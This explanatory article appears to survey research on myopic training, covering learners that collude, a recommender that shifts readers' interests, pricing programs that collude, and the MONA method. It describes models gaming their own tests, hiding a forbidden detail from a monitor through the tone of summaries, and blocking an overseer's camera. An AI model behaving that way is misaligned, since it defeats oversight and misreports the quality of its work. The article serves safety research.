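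One learner, Q-learning with δ = 0, cooperated without any outer process. Q-learning stores an estimated value for each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the program learned to cooperate most of the time, and the cooperation persisted in longer runs of 50,000 rounds. However, this result depended on an unusual start, in which the program had one artificial memory of a defection that followed a defection and its previous move was set to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

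The program's input didn't include its previous move, so it kept one average for each action instead of one for each cell of the table. When it began to favour defection, it defected repeatedly and received −1/2 each time after the first. This lowered the stored value of defecting until it no longer exceeded that of cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both values stayed near −0.07. In the other runs, the program usually defected, so its rare attempts at cooperation mostly followed a defection and earned −1. Its stored values were about −0.92 for cooperation and −0.45 for defection, so it kept defecting. With a separate value for each cell, it could have learned that defecting was better by 1/2 in both rows.

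### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. Several learners rotate through copies of the same environment, so a learner who cooperates loses the 1/2, and the next learner in that copy gets the reward of 1. In population-based training, the next learner is a competitor, so cooperating helps a rival survive.

This brought behaviour close to the basic learners' level in both simple tests, and Q-learning no longer learned to cooperate in any run. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

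Ignoring later rewards didn't remove the incentive to shape them in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In the simulation, showing readers an article always increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. The program only had to predict clicks, but its choices changed both the readers' interests and the mix of readers. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate and both changes faster. The changes sped up only among programs that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't take advantage of the incentive.

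When the researchers added context swapping, the amount of change stayed about the same. They think the method was unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become more different over time. A policy that suits one group of readers may then be wrong for the next, so swapping makes it harder to learn anything.

### When choices are evidence about other choices

A program that reasons about itself could reach a similar kind of cooperation in another way. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic reasoning and illustrates the difference with a button that gives an agent 1 now but takes 10 from it in the next episode (a stretch of play that is scored separately). An agent that cares only about the current episode should press the button.

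But suppose the agent believes that its earlier selves reasoned exactly as it does now. If it presses, they probably pressed too, so it can expect 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if it refrains. It therefore refrains, even though it gives no weight to later rewards. Uncertainty about which episode it is in can have the same effect. Suppose instead that pressing takes 10 from every episode after the thousandth. A myopic agent should then refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the thousandth has already passed.

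Later work by Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, suggests that common training methods discourage this reasoning. Redwood argues that training would remove cooperation between episodes, because an agent that cooperates gives up some of the reward it is trained on. The argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it has led to a higher reward than usual.

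*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a test in which a language model plays against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Each attempt is scored by its average result against other attempts from the same group. If the model cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating earns an attempt about 0.8 on average and defecting earns about 1.8. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though all the copies would do better if the model always cooperated. Redwood Research explains that the policy is fixed while the attempts are sampled, so knowing one copy's move doesn't make the other's any easier to predict.

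After this training, the model also favored causal decision theory more, which judges an action by what it causes rather than what it reveals. This fits the earlier results, in which the basic policy-gradient learner defected and the learners subject to selection cooperated. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise predicts defection when training reinforces individual actions, but possible collusion when it selects whole policies.

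It can still be hard to tell how far ahead a trained program looks. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an agent that cares only about the return on a single action usually behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. Any sequence of actions is also consistent with some myopic goal. For example, an agent that never presses the button might be far-sighted, or its goal in each episode might be not to press it.

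What counts as this round's reward can also be ambiguous. Redwood Research considers an agent that wants the highest reward for its current episode but expects someone to set that reward long afterwards. The agent gives later episodes no weight, but it might still try to please whoever will be in charge when the reward is set.

### Pricing programs

Collusion between firms is a more practical test of whether a low δ changes what programs learn. In a simulation published in 2020, two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. With δ = 0.95, they learned to charge more than the competitive price, and their average profit ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

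Lowering δ had most of the expected effect on the extra profit, which fell from over 80% to 16% by δ = 0.35. Up to about 12 points of the remaining 16 could come from rounding, since the exact competitive price wasn't one of the 15 prices. When δ fell further, the extra profit rose again slightly. Theory doesn't predict this rise, but in Q-learning a change in δ also alters how quickly new experience replaces old estimates.

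Economists disagree about why such programs charge high prices. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, in which case a lower δ should weaken the threat of punishment. High prices might also be a by-product of how the programs explore. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference between earlier results and those of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes to whether programs explore randomly or mechanically. They argue that programs learn genuine collusion when they explore randomly.

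A low δ can't be expected to stop players from raising prices when doing so pays immediately. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a financial market with two players. A market maker decides how strongly trades move the price, and a market taker decides how much to buy or sell. Both want to increase the market value of their cash and holdings.

Suppose the price is 100, the maker holds 30 units and the taker holds 70. If their choices raise the expected price by 2%, the maker gains 60 and the taker 140 in the same round, without either having to threaten anyone. Foscari and colleagues prove that players who maximise the long-run growth of their wealth also favour these overpricing strategies. In simulations, learners that maximised only their current-round reward moved towards overpricing from every starting point tested.

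The incentive disappears if the players' holdings add up to zero, as in a prediction market where every bet has someone on the other side. One player's gain from a higher price is then the other's loss. The model leaves out many forces that restrain real prices, so it isn't a forecast. But it shows that whether short-sighted programs distort a market can depend on who owns what, even if the programs' objectives stay the same.

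### Letting an overseer look ahead

A myopic objective that removes the reason to plan removes useful plans along with harmful ones. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep some of the useful ones. They give a program the current reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The program maximises the sum for the current step only.

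The overseer's forecast replaces the discounted continuation value. A program that learns from actual outcomes may discover a plan that scores well for reasons nobody understands. Under this method, a step towards that plan gets no extra reward unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the program has an incentive to control its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

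They tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for making the tests correct, but not for making them thorough. With ordinary training, which counts the later reward when judging the earlier step, the model learned to write trivially easy tests, so it earned high rewards despite writing poor code. Models trained myopically on the same rewards scored lower on their own tests but did better on a separate set of good tests. The comparison covered ten runs of each method.

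In the second setting, the model had to summarize each application without a certain personal detail, then decide on the application from its summary. In the artificial data, the forbidden detail always indicated the right decision, while the main permitted clue did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the detail through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor almost never detected this. With myopic training, the model scored about as well as possible without the detail. Both results held across five runs.

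The monitor may not have caused the model to conceal the detail. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of the detail instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already inclined not to mention such things.

In the third setting, the researchers varied how far ahead the program looked. On a small grid, the program gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the program can block the camera with one box and then push both in for a total of 2. This takes longer, but the extra point offsets the penalty for 100 steps. With accurate approval, a program that maximised one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended. Programs that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the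 program had to look several steps ahead to finish the task at all. Even with very noisy approval, though, programs that looked ahead by certain numbers of steps got good results without blocking the camera.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. In the second setting, the researchers scored each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model being trained then learned to pass the detail to the fixed copy without the monitor noticing, and the cheating returned. Its objective was still myopic, but the approval score for the current step now depended on the later outcome.

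### What short-sightedness costs

Farquhar and colleagues expect their method to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. Their example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it, so a program trained this way would have struggled to learn it. Losing such a move has no benefit in Go, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward only roughly matches what people want, a baffling plan may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

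Planning can be valuable even in very small problems. Suppose a program has to guess which of two answers is right, and one has a 70% chance. Before guessing, it can request clues that point to the right answer 65% of the time, but each clue reduces the reward for a correct guess by 1%. A single clue doesn't help, because the likelier answer remains likelier even if the clue contradicts it. A program that looks one clue ahead therefore guesses at once and earns 0.70 on average. A program that plans further requests a clue, requests another if the first contradicts the likelier answer, and switches to the other answer if both do, which earns it about 0.73 on average.

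In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained models on problems of this type. Models rewarded for each step separately behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead, while models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like full planners. Changing the step rewards to favour the same actions as the final outcome moved the models' choices towards those actions. An overseer could recover the lost planning in the same way, by approving exactly the actions that lead to the highest final score. But if blocking the camera leads to the highest score, the overseer would have to approve that too.
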